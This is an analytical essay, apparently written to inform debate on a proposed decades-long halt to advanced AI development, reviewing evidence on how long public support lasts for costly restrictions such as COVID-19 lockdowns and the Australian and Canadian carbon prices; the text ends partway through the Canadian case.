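# How long publics support costly restrictions on technology and behavior, and what this implies for a decades-long AI halt

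## What durable public support means and how it is measured

Governments sometimes ask people to accept immediate burdens for benefits they cannot yet see. A carbon tax raises the price of fuel now to limit warming later in the century. A lockdown closes schools to prevent deaths, and if it works, nobody can identify the people it saved. Political scientists have studied piecemeal how long the public will tolerate such policies, using polls, elections and the histories of particular laws, and their answers depend a good deal on which of these they examine.

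The question is pressing because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, wants the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human systems. Nate Soares of the institute has suggested that researchers instead pursue whole brain emulation, which means running a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Together, the two ideas imply a halt that lasts until emulation works, which may take decades.

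### Four measures that can move apart

Commentators who write that a policy is "losing support" may mean any of four things. Stated support is the share of people who tell pollsters they favor the restriction. Adherence is how closely people follow the restriction, whatever they say about it. Votes are those cast in referendums on the restriction and in elections where it is one issue among many. Policy survival is how long the restriction stays in force before a government repeals it, suspends it or makes it ineffective.

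Any two of these can diverge. Many drivers favor speed limits but break them, so stated support is a poor guide to adherence. It can also be a poor guide to votes. Polls in the spring of 2021 showed that a majority of Swiss voters supported a stricter law on carbon dioxide, but 51.6% of those who voted in June rejected it. A policy can also continue after losing majority support, as in Germany, where most people polled in April 2023 opposed closing the last three nuclear reactors, which closed that month anyway. Votes and adherence diverged in the United States in the 1920s, when voters kept electing congressional majorities that supported Prohibition while a large share of those voters kept drinking. A policy can also last without adherence. Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour in 1974 to save oil, and the limit lasted in some form until 1995 although drivers routinely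 ignored it. Nor does a vote for a policy guarantee that it will be carried out. Swedish voters backed a phase-out of nuclear power in 1980, but six reactors still run in Sweden.

The four measures do not matter equally for every restriction. A lockdown fails if ordinary people stop obeying it. An AI halt would mostly bind developers, chip makers and states, so public adherence would matter much less than whether voters keep electing governments that enforce the halt. Evidence on who wore a mask in the tenth month of an epidemic therefore applies only loosely to an AI halt.

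### Costs people see and benefits they never had

A visible cost is a loss that people notice and attribute to the restriction. If drivers notice that fuel has become more expensive but blame the oil companies, the increase is not a visible cost of the carbon tax. A forgone benefit is a gain that people never had because the restriction prevented it, such as cheaper electricity from a reactor that nobody built, or a medicine that a more capable AI system might have helped to find.

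People generally mind a loss more than they mind missing a gain of the same size, so a restriction that only makes people forgo gains ought to face less political opposition. A moratorium bans new activity and leaves existing activity in place, so it mostly makes people forgo gains. A phase-out shuts down existing activity, so workers lose their jobs, a town loses revenue and power bills may rise.

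An AI halt would be a moratorium if its limit were set above the systems people already use. If the limit were lower, it would be a phase-out, and users would know exactly what they had lost. But even under a moratorium, the forgone benefits would stay hard to notice only while nobody else enjoyed them, and a single country outside the agreement could make them visible by offering the missing product.

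### Why discounting is not enough

Economists usually deal with a delayed benefit by discounting it. Suppose a benefit will be worth B when it arrives, t years from now, and people mark it down at a rate r for each year of waiting. Then:

present value = B / (1 + r)^t

A benefit 30 years away keeps 41% of its value when discounted at 3% a year, and 23% at 5%. Once a restriction is under way, the benefit gets closer and its discounted value rises, so this kind of impatience doesn't explain why people would abandon a long restriction partway through.

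| Years until the benefit arrives | Value kept at 3% a year | Value kept at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 41% | 23% |
| 20 | 55% | 38% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

As the benefit approaches, its present value rises and the total of the remaining payments falls. If a household discounts the future at 5% a year and pays one unit at the end of each year until the benefit arrives, the benefit must be worth about 66 units for the household to break even with 30 years to go, 33 units with 20 years to go, and 13 with 10 years to go. A household that accepted the bargain at the outset therefore has a stronger reason to continue with each passing year. Discounting can explain why support is low from the start, but it cannot, on its own, explain why support declines as the payoff approaches.

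People who give extra weight to the present complicate this a little, because they may support a restriction while its burdens are in the future and oppose it once those burdens begin. That would cause support to drop at the start, which is different from a decline in the eighth year.

So if support falls, something else has changed. The cost may have turned out higher than people expected, or they may have stopped believing in the benefit (researchers have run survey experiments on the timing of costs partly to separate impatience from this kind of distrust). New voters may have replaced the ones who agreed to the trade-off. Or the endpoint may have moved back, so that t never got smaller. This is a particular worry for a halt that ends with a scientific achievement instead of on a set date. If emulation is 30 years away today and still 30 years away a decade from now, the benefit stays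 at 41% or 23% of its value, and the household has paid ten units without getting any closer to it.

### How opinion moves after a policy starts

Three general accounts address the gap. One is about the demand for more policy, another is about attention to the problem, and the third is about the groups that form around a law. They differ more in subject than in their view of human nature.

*The Public as Thermostat* (Wlezien, 1995) compares the public to a thermostat. When people have less of a policy than they want, they signal for more, and the signal weakens or stops once the government supplies it. The model is R = P* − P, where P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the current level, and R is the public's relative preference, or how much more or less policy it wants.

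Suppose a voter wants restrictions on some technology at strictness 6 on a ten-point scale, in a country where strictness is at 2. Her R is +4, and she tells a pollster that the government is doing too little. The government then raises the strictness to 7. Her R is now −1, and she answers that the government is doing too much. A newspaper would report that she had turned against regulation, even though she still wants strictness at 6.

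Wlezien tested the idea on American federal spending. Since 1973, surveys had asked whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on defense, big cities, education, the environment, health and welfare. He subtracted the "too much" share from the "too little" share to get the net demand for more spending, then compared its yearly changes with changes in congressional appropriations from 1977 to 1991. When appropriations rose, net demand fell, both for defense and across the set of social programs. For defense, he used the public's dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in for P*, which can't be observed directly, reasoning that people want more defense when the threat looks bigger.

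The public can learn enough about policy from the news to behave this way, according to Stuart Soroka and Wlezien in the Niskanen Center podcast episode *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022). They find that television and newspaper coverage gives a good signal of where national policy is heading, and that the public as a whole responds to it, including people who are not especially well informed.

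The model implies that demand for more restriction falls when a long restriction begins, then stays level as long as neither its strictness nor the public's preferred strictness (P*) changes. Demand would keep falling under a carbon price that rises every year, but not under a fixed ban. After a repeal, demand should recover. If P* follows the perceived threat, as it seemed to with the Soviet Union, then a restriction that works well enough to make the danger look remote will lower the amount of restriction people want. That step is an extrapolation, since Wlezien studied budgets, not bans. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins, Stimson and colleagues also say they think the thermostat model fits issues that divide the parties, while issues of cultural shift follow long trends as a society's values change. The model might therefore not apply to a restriction that both parties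 accept.

*Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes how public attention, as distinct from preference, moves through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". First, experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. A dramatic event then alarms the public, which is also euphoric about how quickly society can solve the problem. In the third stage, people slowly realize what they would have to give up for a solution, and that the problem is bound up with arrangements that benefit millions. Downs's example was smog, which comes from the cars that people keep buying because they like getting about. Attention then declines as some people get discouraged, others suppress the thought or grow bored, and a newer issue takes over. Finally, the problem enters what Downs called "a twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional revivals.

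Downs argues that in the last stage of the cycle, agencies and programs created at the height of public interest almost always persist and often continue to have some effect. The Office of Economic Opportunity, created for the War on Poverty, was still operating when he wrote, though poverty had faded as a central public issue. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested this part of the argument using the record of American federal organizations. Organizational activity peaked during the period of greatest public concern or just after it, and later reorganizations typically replaced the original bodies with successors.

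Public support can last after attention fades. Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern* reviewed a decade of American polling and found that people had largely stopped mentioning pollution when asked to name the country's biggest problems, but support for environmental protection had held up. Someone who judged the environmental movement by the "biggest problems" question alone would have wrongly concluded that it was over.

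On Downs's account, a long restriction will lose the public's attention within a few years, and it will survive if its founders used the early alarm to build institutions that can run without that attention. He thought this cycle was typical of problems that hurt a minority, that stem from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful few, and that are not exciting in themselves. A successful AI halt would fit the last two conditions well, because AI has many users and some very rich producers, and a catastrophe that doesn't happen gives the news little to show. The first condition fits less well, because the feared harm would fall on everyone, but until it does, there are no victims to keep the public's attention on the issue.

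The remaining account, policy feedback, is more hopeful. It holds that a policy, once in place, changes the politics around it. In an influential 1993 statement of the idea, the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that policies give people resources and lead them to make commitments that would be hard to undo. The usual example is Social Security, the American public pension, which gave older people income, free time and a reason to follow politics. When politicians proposed cuts in the 1980s and 1990s, large numbers of older people wrote to their representatives and helped defeat the cuts.

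Unlike pensions, however, restrictions mostly take something away from people. In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, a study of the 2010 American health insurance law, Lawrence Jacobs and Suzanne Mettler point out that scholars had concentrated on benefits, and they expect burdens such as taxes and restrictions on behavior to produce feedback too. That feedback can build support or opposition. In France, Germany and the Netherlands, people became more favorable to smoking bans after the bans took effect. In several American states, utilities and fossil fuel companies increased their opposition to clean energy laws once they understood what the laws would cost them. European support for biofuels began with a coalition of farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups, but part of it defected when the effects on land use and food prices became clearer.

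Smoking bans are an attractive precedent for advocates of any restriction. They worked because people got the benefit the same evening, in the same room where they bore the burden. A restriction with a distant benefit needs some other group that would visibly lose from repeal. Where such a group exists, policy feedback implies that support strengthens over time and that the risk of repeal is greatest in the early years. Where none exists, the organized losers face no organized opposition. An AI halt would benefit everyone, a group often too diffuse to organize politically, while its losers would include some of the best-funded companies in the world. Workers whose jobs the halt protected, or laboratories with public money for emulation, could become its defenders, but someone would have to design the halt to make that happen.

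### Which cases can test this

No government has tried a decades-long AI halt, so the evidence must come from other restrictions. The useful ones put a noticeable burden on the general public for a benefit that was distant or hard to see, and they left a record of repeated polls, votes or both. COVID-19 rules, carbon prices and nuclear bans meet that description, and their outcomes vary widely. Australia and Canada repealed carbon prices that households paid, France froze its carbon tax, and Sweden kept one that dates from 1991. Germany completed its exit from nuclear power. Austria, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland held referendums on nuclear power and ended up with different policies.

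A study of durable support needs to include restrictions that lasted as well as those that were repealed. Swedish drivers have paid higher bills under a carbon price for more than three decades, so higher bills alone cannot explain why the Australian and Canadian schemes ended. The cause must be something that Sweden lacked or managed better, and researchers could not identify it by studying only repealed carbon prices, all of which raised energy bills. Studying only the restrictions that lasted would also mislead, because endurance would look like the normal result of good design.

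A restriction that ends because it has served its purpose, as some pandemic rules did, has not failed in the way a repealed tax has, even if it lasted a much shorter time. A restriction still in force could yet be repealed, so its duration to date is only a minimum. All the countries on the list are rich democracies that could change their own rules without other countries' agreement. An international halt would be harder to leave because a government would have to break an agreement, but it would also be more fragile in one respect, since voters could see another country leave first.

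## COVID-19 restrictions, 2020 to 2022

In March 2020 governments told a large part of the world's population to stay at home, and by the autumn commentators were saying that people had had enough. This became known as pandemic fatigue, a decline over time in people's motivation to follow protective rules during an epidemic. Motivation is hard to observe, so most of the evidence is about behavior, which is ambiguous. People may have gone out more because the rules loosened or because fewer of their neighbors were ill, even if they were no more tired of the rules than in April.

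### How far adherence fell

Researchers tested the claim with surveys of 238,797 people in 14 countries and mobile phone data from 124 countries, covering March to December 2020, before most people could get a vaccine. Governments relaxed many rules that summer, so people would have gone out more even if everyone had obeyed. To account for this, the researchers used a daily record of each country's policies to estimate how behavior changed at a given level of strictness. They compared each later month with the first 30 days after a country's first compulsory measure.

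| What the researchers measured | Change by the sixth month | Change by the eighth or ninth month |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings (survey, five-point scale) | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out (survey, five-point scale) | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask (survey, five-point scale) | +0.73 | +0.99 |
| Share of time spent at home (phones) | −6.8 points | −6.0 points |
| Visits to shops and leisure venues (phones) | +19.3 points | +15.6 points |

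Distancing fell for about six months, more slowly as time went on, and then recovered a little. Mask wearing kept rising. Distancing fell in every world region, in rich and poor countries, among men and women, and in every age group.

Survey and phone data show similar falls in distancing when measured in standard deviations, which express a change relative to the ordinary spread of the figures. Self-reported distancing fell by 0.76 standard deviations and time at home by 0.65. The percentage falls differ more. Self-reported distancing dropped by 15%, whereas people gave up 44% of the extra time they had at first spent at home. Much of that gap comes from the different scales. The surveys used a five-point scale with no true zero, so a percentage fall on it means little. The average went from 4.2 to about 3.6, which still indicates a fairly cautious population.

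The recovery was only 15% to 19% of the earlier fall. Adjusting for the weather, online searches about the virus and the trend in deaths reduced it to between 5% and 13%, so a good part of the recovery was probably people reacting to the second wave. Most of the fall remained after the same adjustment.

*Lockdowns lose one third of their impact on mobility in a month*, another study of phone data, suggests a quicker loss. Its comparison of 59 countries also hints that people who had already reduced their movement before a lockdown rebounded more during it, but the correlation is weak (−0.23) and could be chance (p = 0.08).

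Some behavioral scientists doubted that adherence was falling. *The fading impact of lockdowns* cites Susan Michie and colleagues, who noted that surveys showed little or no sustained drop in adherence and that motivation to follow the regulations had stayed high. In *Who develops pandemic fatigue?*, Taylor, Rachor and Asmundson (2022) asked 5,812 American and Canadian adults during the pandemic's second year how their distancing had changed over the past year. A statistical analysis sorted the respondents into two groups, the 92% who were still adhering and the 8% who reported a progressive decline.

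These findings can be reconciled with the phone data. In the spring of 2020, many frightened people did more than the law required. Someone who was allowed one walk a day but took none could later start taking it. Her phone would record more movement, but she would truthfully tell a survey that she followed the rules. Some of the measured decline may therefore reflect people dropping extra caution, which threatens a policy much less than disobedience does. However, Taylor and colleagues relied on people's memories of their own compliance, so 8% is probably an underestimate.

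### Why distancing slipped and masks did not

Distancing becomes a greater sacrifice the longer it lasts, since missing one family birthday is much easier than missing all of them for eight months. Masks are most annoying in the first week, and then people get used to them, as drivers did with seatbelts. On this account, people will keep up precautions that get easier with repetition and gradually drop those that get harder.

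Other explanations fit less well. Distancing fell further in rich countries than in poor ones, although the reverse should have happened if people went out mainly because they could not afford to stay in. Visits to shops and leisure venues rose by 21.5 points by the sixth month in rich countries, against 14.7 points in low-income countries. Mask wearing rose throughout Europe's quiet summer, when it should have fallen if people had come to think the virus less dangerous. Stronger or weaker policing might explain some of the pattern, but nobody had comparable policing records across countries. The researchers suspected several causes at once.

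Habit can't fully explain the increase in mask wearing either. Masks were scarce in the first weeks, and official advice on them became clearer as the year went on, so some increase was likely anyway. Mask wearing also didn't increase everywhere. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* mentions surveys in five cities in Australia, Britain and the United States that found that mask wearing declined along with other precautions.

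Distancing declined less in countries where people generally trust one another. Visits to shops and leisure venues there rose by 15.1 points at the worst moment, compared with 24.2 points in less trusting countries. One plausible reason is that staying at home only protects the community if others do it too, so people who expect others to go out have little reason to continue. The finding is a correlation, and the trusting countries had also started from a lower level of distancing. Surprisingly, countries with high and low confidence in institutions showed similar trends.

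An AI halt would not require this kind of daily effort, but weariness could still affect the halt by changing what people think of their governments.

### Italy's colored tiers

If daily effort wears people down, they should tire of stricter rules faster. Italy's regional tiers made it possible to test this. From November 2020, the government placed each region in a yellow, orange or red tier based on a weekly risk assessment. Yellow meant a curfew from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., among other limits, and red meant a general stay-at-home order. Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin (2022), in *Evidence of pandemic fatigue associated with stricter tiered COVID-19 restrictions*, tracked the movements of Facebook users and the time that Google users spent at home in all 20 regions until May 2021.

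Their fullest model has three parts. Each tier has its own starting level of movement. Movement then drifts upward everywhere from 6 November, by 0.082 points a day. Finally, each tier has a drift of its own, which starts again whenever a region enters it:

change in movement = starting level of the tier + 0.082 × (days since 6 November) + drift of the tier × (days since the tier began)

The next table adds the two drifts together, using the coefficients for the Facebook data.

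| Tier | Starting level, compared with baseline | Total drift per day | Drift over two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | −41.0% | +0.24 points | +3.3 points |
| Orange | −29.7% | +0.09 points | +1.2 points |
| Yellow | −21.1% | +0.07 points | +1.0 points |

Delussu and colleagues summarize this as adherence falling twice as fast in the strictest tier as in the least strict. The ratio is about 3.3 for Facebook movements and 1.5 for time at home, so "twice" is a fair but rough middle figure.

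The red tier kept most of its effect. It began with 20 points less movement than the yellow tier, and the difference closed by about 0.165 points a day. At that pace, people under the red tier's stay-at-home order would have needed about 120 days to become as mobile as people under the yellow tier's curfew. No region stayed in the red tier nearly that long, so this is an extrapolation, but it shows how slowly the difference closed.

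The evidence for the general drift is also much stronger than the evidence for a faster drift under the red tier. A model with only the general drift accounts for 45.3% of the variation in movement, and adding a separate drift for each tier raises this to 45.4%. The general drift could have other explanations, since winter turned to spring during the study and about 30% of Italians had received a vaccine by mid-May. But the more dangerous Alpha variant arrived in the same months and may have made people more careful. Adding cases, hospital admissions or intensive care admissions to the model didn't change the results.

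Strict rules can be worthwhile even if people tire of them faster. Delussu and colleagues cite French research in which adherence fell faster in the second lockdown than in the first, but milder measures still did worse over the long run because they left more of the virus in circulation.

### Measuring weariness itself

The movement data cannot show whether people were weary, so researchers had to ask them. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* presents a short questionnaire and results from three surveys in Denmark and Germany, with 34,582 participants in total. Respondents rate their agreement with statements about, for example, being sick of hearing about COVID-19 or feeling worn down by the rules.

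A valid fatigue scale should produce scores that correlate with something outside the questionnaire, and people who scored higher did report following the recommendations less. That correlation doesn't show which caused the other, since people who have already stopped bothering may call it exhaustion afterward. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 1,584 people in which they altered how demotivated participants felt, and found that greater demotivation lowered their intention to adhere. This makes a causal effect credible, but only on intentions, which people often don't act on.

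Fatigue also affected politics. *Pandemic fatigue fueled political discontent during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jørgensen, Bor, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 49,116 people in eight Western democracies from September 2020 to July 2021. Fatigue rose over time and as rules became stricter, and it eased when more people were dying. Fatigued respondents were more likely to sympathize with protests and to believe conspiracy theories.

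This matters more for a long restriction than how often people went to the shops. Policing can deal with a few rule-breakers, but not with voters who have concluded that the rule is a fraud. The finding about deaths also suggests that people weren't simply exhausted, since a deadly winter should have made exhaustion worse. People seem to have weighed the burden of restrictions against the danger they could see, and to have been most irritated when they saw no danger.

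### Support through successive lockdowns

Support for the rules declined less than distancing did. In Britain, YouGov found that about nine in ten people backed the lockdown of March 2020. About seven in ten backed the English lockdown that November, and about eight in ten backed the next one in January 2021, when hospitals were filling up again. The rise in support between the second and third lockdowns suggests that the public was not simply running out of patience.

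*Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* describes a two-wave British survey in which people on average kept supporting every measure they were asked about, but less strongly as the first year passed. A headline figure of "support" versus "oppose" doesn't show this decline. It may still matter later, since lukewarm supporters are easier to persuade to back repeal.

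American support for restrictions fell sooner. AP-NORC polls put support for stay-at-home orders at about eight in ten in April 2020 and about six in ten in May. In surveys, support for social distancing also fell between April and June, then held steady until November even as people continued to distance less. *To what extent is alcohol consumption in social gatherings associated with observance*, a review of research on drinking and adherence to the rules, cites an American study in which adherence fell in every region from a high in early April to a low in late November, with the largest drop in distancing.

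People can support a rule and break it without being especially hypocritical, because support is a view about what everyone should do, while adherence depends on what each person can manage. A cleaner without sick pay may think that infected people should stay at home and still go to work with a cough. Britain offered no financial support for self-isolation until the autumn of 2020, according to an account on the website of the Behavioural Insights Team, which advised the British government on applying behavioral science.

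*Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* draws on six rounds of surveys, 12 weeks apart, of 20,475 people in the Netherlands from December 2020 to March 2022. Among them, by contrast, support for most measures rose and fell with the severity of the epidemic and the strictness of the rules, while adherence stayed mostly stable. The study began nine months into the pandemic, so it missed the steep early decline in distancing recorded in the 14-country surveys. By then, the Dutch may have settled into routines that no longer depended on their opinion of the latest rules.

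Support can come back, as it did in the Dutch and British figures. On the thermostat account, the amount of restriction people wanted rose and fell with the threat.

Length may still matter in its own right. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* also describes an experiment in Germany in which a longer duration reduced people's acceptance of a lockdown more than any other factor, while the extent and flexibility of the restrictions made little difference. A survey in Spain likewise found people less willing to accept confinement the longer it would last. Both studies asked about hypothetical lockdowns, so they are better evidence of how people judge a proposed restriction than of how long they would endure one. They suggest that announcing a very long restriction at the outset reduces support for it, even if the daily burden is light.

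### The British argument over "behavioural fatigue"

Even before the first lockdown, British policy assumed that people would tire of restrictions. Until 16 March 2020, the government planned to slow the epidemic rather than suppress it, partly because it expected immunity to spread as about 60% of the population caught the virus. It also believed people would tolerate tough measures for only a short time, so starting too early would waste their patience.

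Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, made the second argument in public. At a press conference on 12 March, he called behavioral science an important part of the case and said its findings were "probably common sense to everybody in this audience". Boris Johnson, the prime minister, later testified that Whitty and the chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, had repeatedly warned him about "behavioural fatigue".

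Behavioral scientists objected almost at once. Pagel, in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic*, recalls that hundreds of them signed an open letter asking what evidence there was for delaying measures over fears of "behavioural fatigue". The Independent's *Government delayed lockdown over fears of 'behavioural fatigue'* reported that Robert West, who sat on SPI-B, the committee that advised the government on behavior, said the term had not come from the committee and did not exist in the scientific literature.

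David Halpern, who ran the Behavioural Insights Team in 2020, has given the fullest version of the objection. He doesn't dismiss the idea that compliance fades, since people do give up on diets and stop taking their pills once they feel better. But effort can also turn into habit, depending on the behavior and the circumstances. An early review had found that most people complied with quarantines, and records from American cities in the influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919 showed high compliance that began to weaken only in the later lockdowns. Halpern was also fairly confident that people in a trusting country like Britain would press one another to comply. He was not a neutral observer, because his team was one of several advising the government on behavior at the time.

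*Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), the second report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, describes a fragmented approach in which behavioral teams in the Cabinet Office and Downing Street worked alongside SPI-B. Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, gives "behavioural fatigue" as an example of advice for which nobody was properly accountable. This scientific-sounding idea had reached the prime minister without going through the committee that existed to check it.

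According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's announcement of its findings, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), modeling suggests that a compulsory lockdown on or just after 16 March, a week earlier than the real one, would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July. Those deaths can't all be attributed to a theory about fatigue. Pagel points out that SAGE, the government's main scientific advisory group, recommended a lockdown only a few days before it happened, or a week at most. The BBC's summary of the report adds that the experts didn't realize how widely the virus had already spread.

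Distancing did slip later, which supported the fatigue theory more than its critics expected. But the theory was still a bad argument for waiting, because delay increases how much patience the government will need from the public. Concern about fatigue was therefore a reason to act early. Suppose infections double every three and a half days without a lockdown and halve every two weeks with one. A week's delay then multiplies infections by four, and it takes four extra weeks of lockdown to bring them back to the level at which an earlier lockdown would have started. These numbers are only illustrative, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry similarly concluded that with earlier restrictions, the compulsory lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary.

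### Elimination in New Zealand and China

New Zealand and China both tried to eliminate the virus, which means stopping all local transmission instead of keeping it at a level hospitals can handle. Both closed their borders and imposed strict lockdowns whenever cases appeared, but they ended the policy in very different ways.

New Zealand entered a strict national lockdown on 25 March 2020 and lifted nearly all domestic restrictions on 8 June. In April, almost nine in ten people polled by Colmar Brunton approved of the government's response. In October, Jacinda Ardern's Labour Party won half the party vote and the first outright majority since the country adopted proportional representation in the 1990s. Voters were also judging her on other issues, but they clearly did not punish her for the lockdown.

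The government also gave people a reason to think the policy would end. In January 2021 Ardern said the border would stay largely closed until New Zealanders had been vaccinated. The Delta variant reached the country in August, and a lockdown in Auckland failed to eliminate it. On 4 October she announced a gradual move away from elimination, and later that month she set a target of vaccinating 90% of eligible people in every health district. Auckland's lockdown ended in early December after 107 days, when some districts had still not reached the target.

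Approval of the government's handling fell during those months in Auckland. In February 2022, protesters against vaccine mandates began an occupation of Parliament's grounds that lasted over three weeks. New Zealand had already given up on elimination by then. The backlash came from a minority and was mostly about the means of reaching the endpoint.

China's leaders set no comparable condition. By late 2022 about 90% of the population had received two vaccine doses, but the government did not treat this as a reason to lift restrictions, partly because too few very old people had received a booster. The more contagious Omicron variant had also made elimination far harder. Shanghai, a city of about 25 million, spent roughly two months in lockdown in spring 2022, and people elsewhere could see that they might be locked down at any time, with no limit on how often.

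On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment building in Ürümqi killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had slowed the rescue, which officials denied. Over the following days crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Some protesters held up blank sheets of paper, and a few called for Xi Jinping to step down. On 7 December the government abandoned most of its zero-COVID policy.

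The protests probably hastened the end of zero-COVID, but the government had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, and local authorities were short of money for mass testing. By late November China was also recording around 40,000 new cases a day, so the policy was failing to achieve its aim. The protests do show that anger had become widespread and strong enough for people to take a serious personal risk.

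Polls could hardly have established what the Chinese public thought of the restrictions. Foreign organizations need official permission to run surveys in China, and respondents have good reason to be careful. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used a list experiment to measure this caution in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). In a list experiment, one group sees several harmless statements, and each person reports only how many they agree with. A second group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.6, about 60% agree with the sensitive one, but no individual has revealed their view. When asked directly, more than 90% of respondents expressed support for the Communist Party. The list experiment put support between 50% and 70%, which the researchers consider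 an upper limit.

Less political questions are probably safer to answer. *Korean and Chinese citizens' pandemic fatigue and related factors* reports average fatigue scores of 3.47 in China and 3.67 in South Korea, with the largest difference on being tired of media discussion of COVID-19. This suggests that people grew weary under both systems of government. The scores don't show how many Chinese people wanted zero-COVID to end, since a person can be sick of hearing about a virus and still approve of the policy against it. Chinese surveys can thus be useful for studying moods and habits, and for comparing groups that are equally cautious about answering, but they are close to worthless as a measure of support for a policy so closely identified with the country's leader.

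New Zealand and China differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of having an endpoint. New Zealanders could vote their government out, and their press was free to report on the costs. They also had long stretches of nearly normal life between June 2020 and August 2021, so high support over those months is weak evidence that people will tolerate long hardship. (China had similar stretches before Omicron.) The British public overwhelmingly supported the first lockdown even though, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, none of Britain's four governments had a strategy for when or how to leave it when they entered it. People will evidently accept an open-ended restriction for some months when they are frightened. New Zealand's experience suggests that a believable endpoint helps sustain support after that, but that a government should expect resistance if the endpoint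 requires people to do something many of them resent.

### How people judge the restrictions now

Nearly five years after the restrictions began, a minority of Americans thought there had been too many. In a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2025, roughly 44% said the limits on public activity in their area had been about right, 38% said there should have been fewer, and 18% said there should have been more. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to say there should have been fewer.

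These respondents know how the pandemic turned out and have had years to hear their own party's version of it, so their answers are not a continuation of the 2020 polls. Someone who wanted stricter rules in April 2020 may sincerely remember having had doubts all along. Still, roughly six in ten Americans said in retrospect that the restrictions had been about right or too light, although many of them had stopped keeping their distance within months.

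## Carbon prices repealed despite compensation: Australia and Canada

Lockdowns required daily effort from everyone, while a carbon price requires much less. People pay more for fuel, decide for themselves whether to use less of it, and may get the money back from the government. Australia and Canada both repealed their carbon prices despite compensating households, which economists have long hoped would make such prices tolerable to voters.

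### How a rebate can leave the incentive in place

A government can price carbon dioxide by taxing each tonne at a set rate, or by limiting total emissions and letting companies trade permits. Under either system, people cut emissions where cutting is cheaper than paying, so the government doesn't have to find out what cuts would cost each company. At $65 a tonne, a company that can avoid a tonne for $40 will avoid it, and a company whose cheapest option costs $200 will pay.

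A rebate preserves this incentive as long as its size doesn't depend on how much fuel a household burns. In Canada it depended mainly on province and family size. The Government of Canada's *Eligible Canadian residents to receive their first pollution pricing rebate* (2024) put the quarterly payment for a family of four at $244 in Ontario and $386 in Alberta.

For example, such a family in Ontario faced a carbon price of $65 a tonne in the year from April 2023. The fuel quantities below are illustrative, but the rates and the rebate are real.

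| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Charge on gasoline | 2,400 litres × 14.31 cents | $343 |
| Charge on natural gas for heating | 2,300 cubic metres × 12.39 cents | $285 |
| Sales tax on both charges | 13% | $82 |
| Total paid | | $710 |
| Rebate | 4 × $244 | $976 |
| Gain | | $266 |

The family would have come out ahead either way, but driving a fifth less would have saved it another $78 without reducing its $976 rebate. A family that burned 5,000 litres of gasoline and heated a large house with 3,500 cubic metres of gas would have lost about $320, because its rebate was no bigger.

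The true gain was somewhat below $266, since truckers and shops passed on part of their own carbon costs to customers. Our family paid about $8 extra at each of 48 fill-ups of a 50-liter tank, but received the rebate in four bank deposits.

### Australia, 2012 to 2014

On 1 July 2012, Julia Gillard's Labor government introduced a carbon price of A$23 a tonne, paid by a few hundred of the largest emitters. Households felt it mainly through their electricity bills, because the government had exempted fuel for private cars. The Treasury expected it to cost the average household A$9.90 a week, and the government promised A$10.10 a week in tax cuts and higher pensions and benefits.

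The price was in political trouble before it took effect. Gillard had promised voters in 2010 that there would be no carbon tax under a government she led. Tony Abbott, the leader of the opposition, campaigned on the broken promise and called the 2013 election a referendum on the tax. His coalition won easily that September, although voters were also judging a Labor Party that had twice replaced a sitting prime minister. Parliament repealed the price in July 2014, two years after it took effect.

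Abbott had also promised to keep the tax cuts and pension increases that people had already received as compensation. Voters could therefore get rid of the carbon price without losing that money, so compensated households had no financial reason to defend it.

A decade later, 56% of Australians supported introducing an emissions trading scheme or a carbon tax, and 41% opposed one, according to the Lowy Institute's *Potential federal government policies on climate change* (2025). This is roughly what the thermostat model predicts after a repeal. But the question didn't mention a price, and neither major party is offering to bring the old scheme back.

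### Canada, 2019 to 2026

Under Canada's federal carbon pricing system, households and small businesses paid a charge on fuel, and large industrial plants paid under separate rules. The fuel charge applied only in provinces without an adequate carbon price of their own, which by 2024 meant every province except British Columbia and Quebec. It started at $20 a tonne in April 2019 and reached $50 in 2022, $65 in 2023 and $80 in 2024. The government planned to continue raising it to $170 in 2030.

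The charge survived two elections. In October 2019 Justin Trudeau's Liberals lost seats and got fewer votes than the Conservatives, who had promised to repeal it, but parties that favored a carbon price together won over 60% of the vote. In September 2021 the Liberals won again, but by then the Conservatives were proposing their own consumer carbon price at a lower rate. No major party proposed ending consumer carbon pricing that year, so the 2021 result is weak evidence of how many voters wanted to end it.

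The cost of living then rose, with inflation peaking at 8.1% in June 2022. That September, the Conservatives chose Pierre Poilievre as their leader. He promised to "axe the tax" and repeated the phrase for more than two years.

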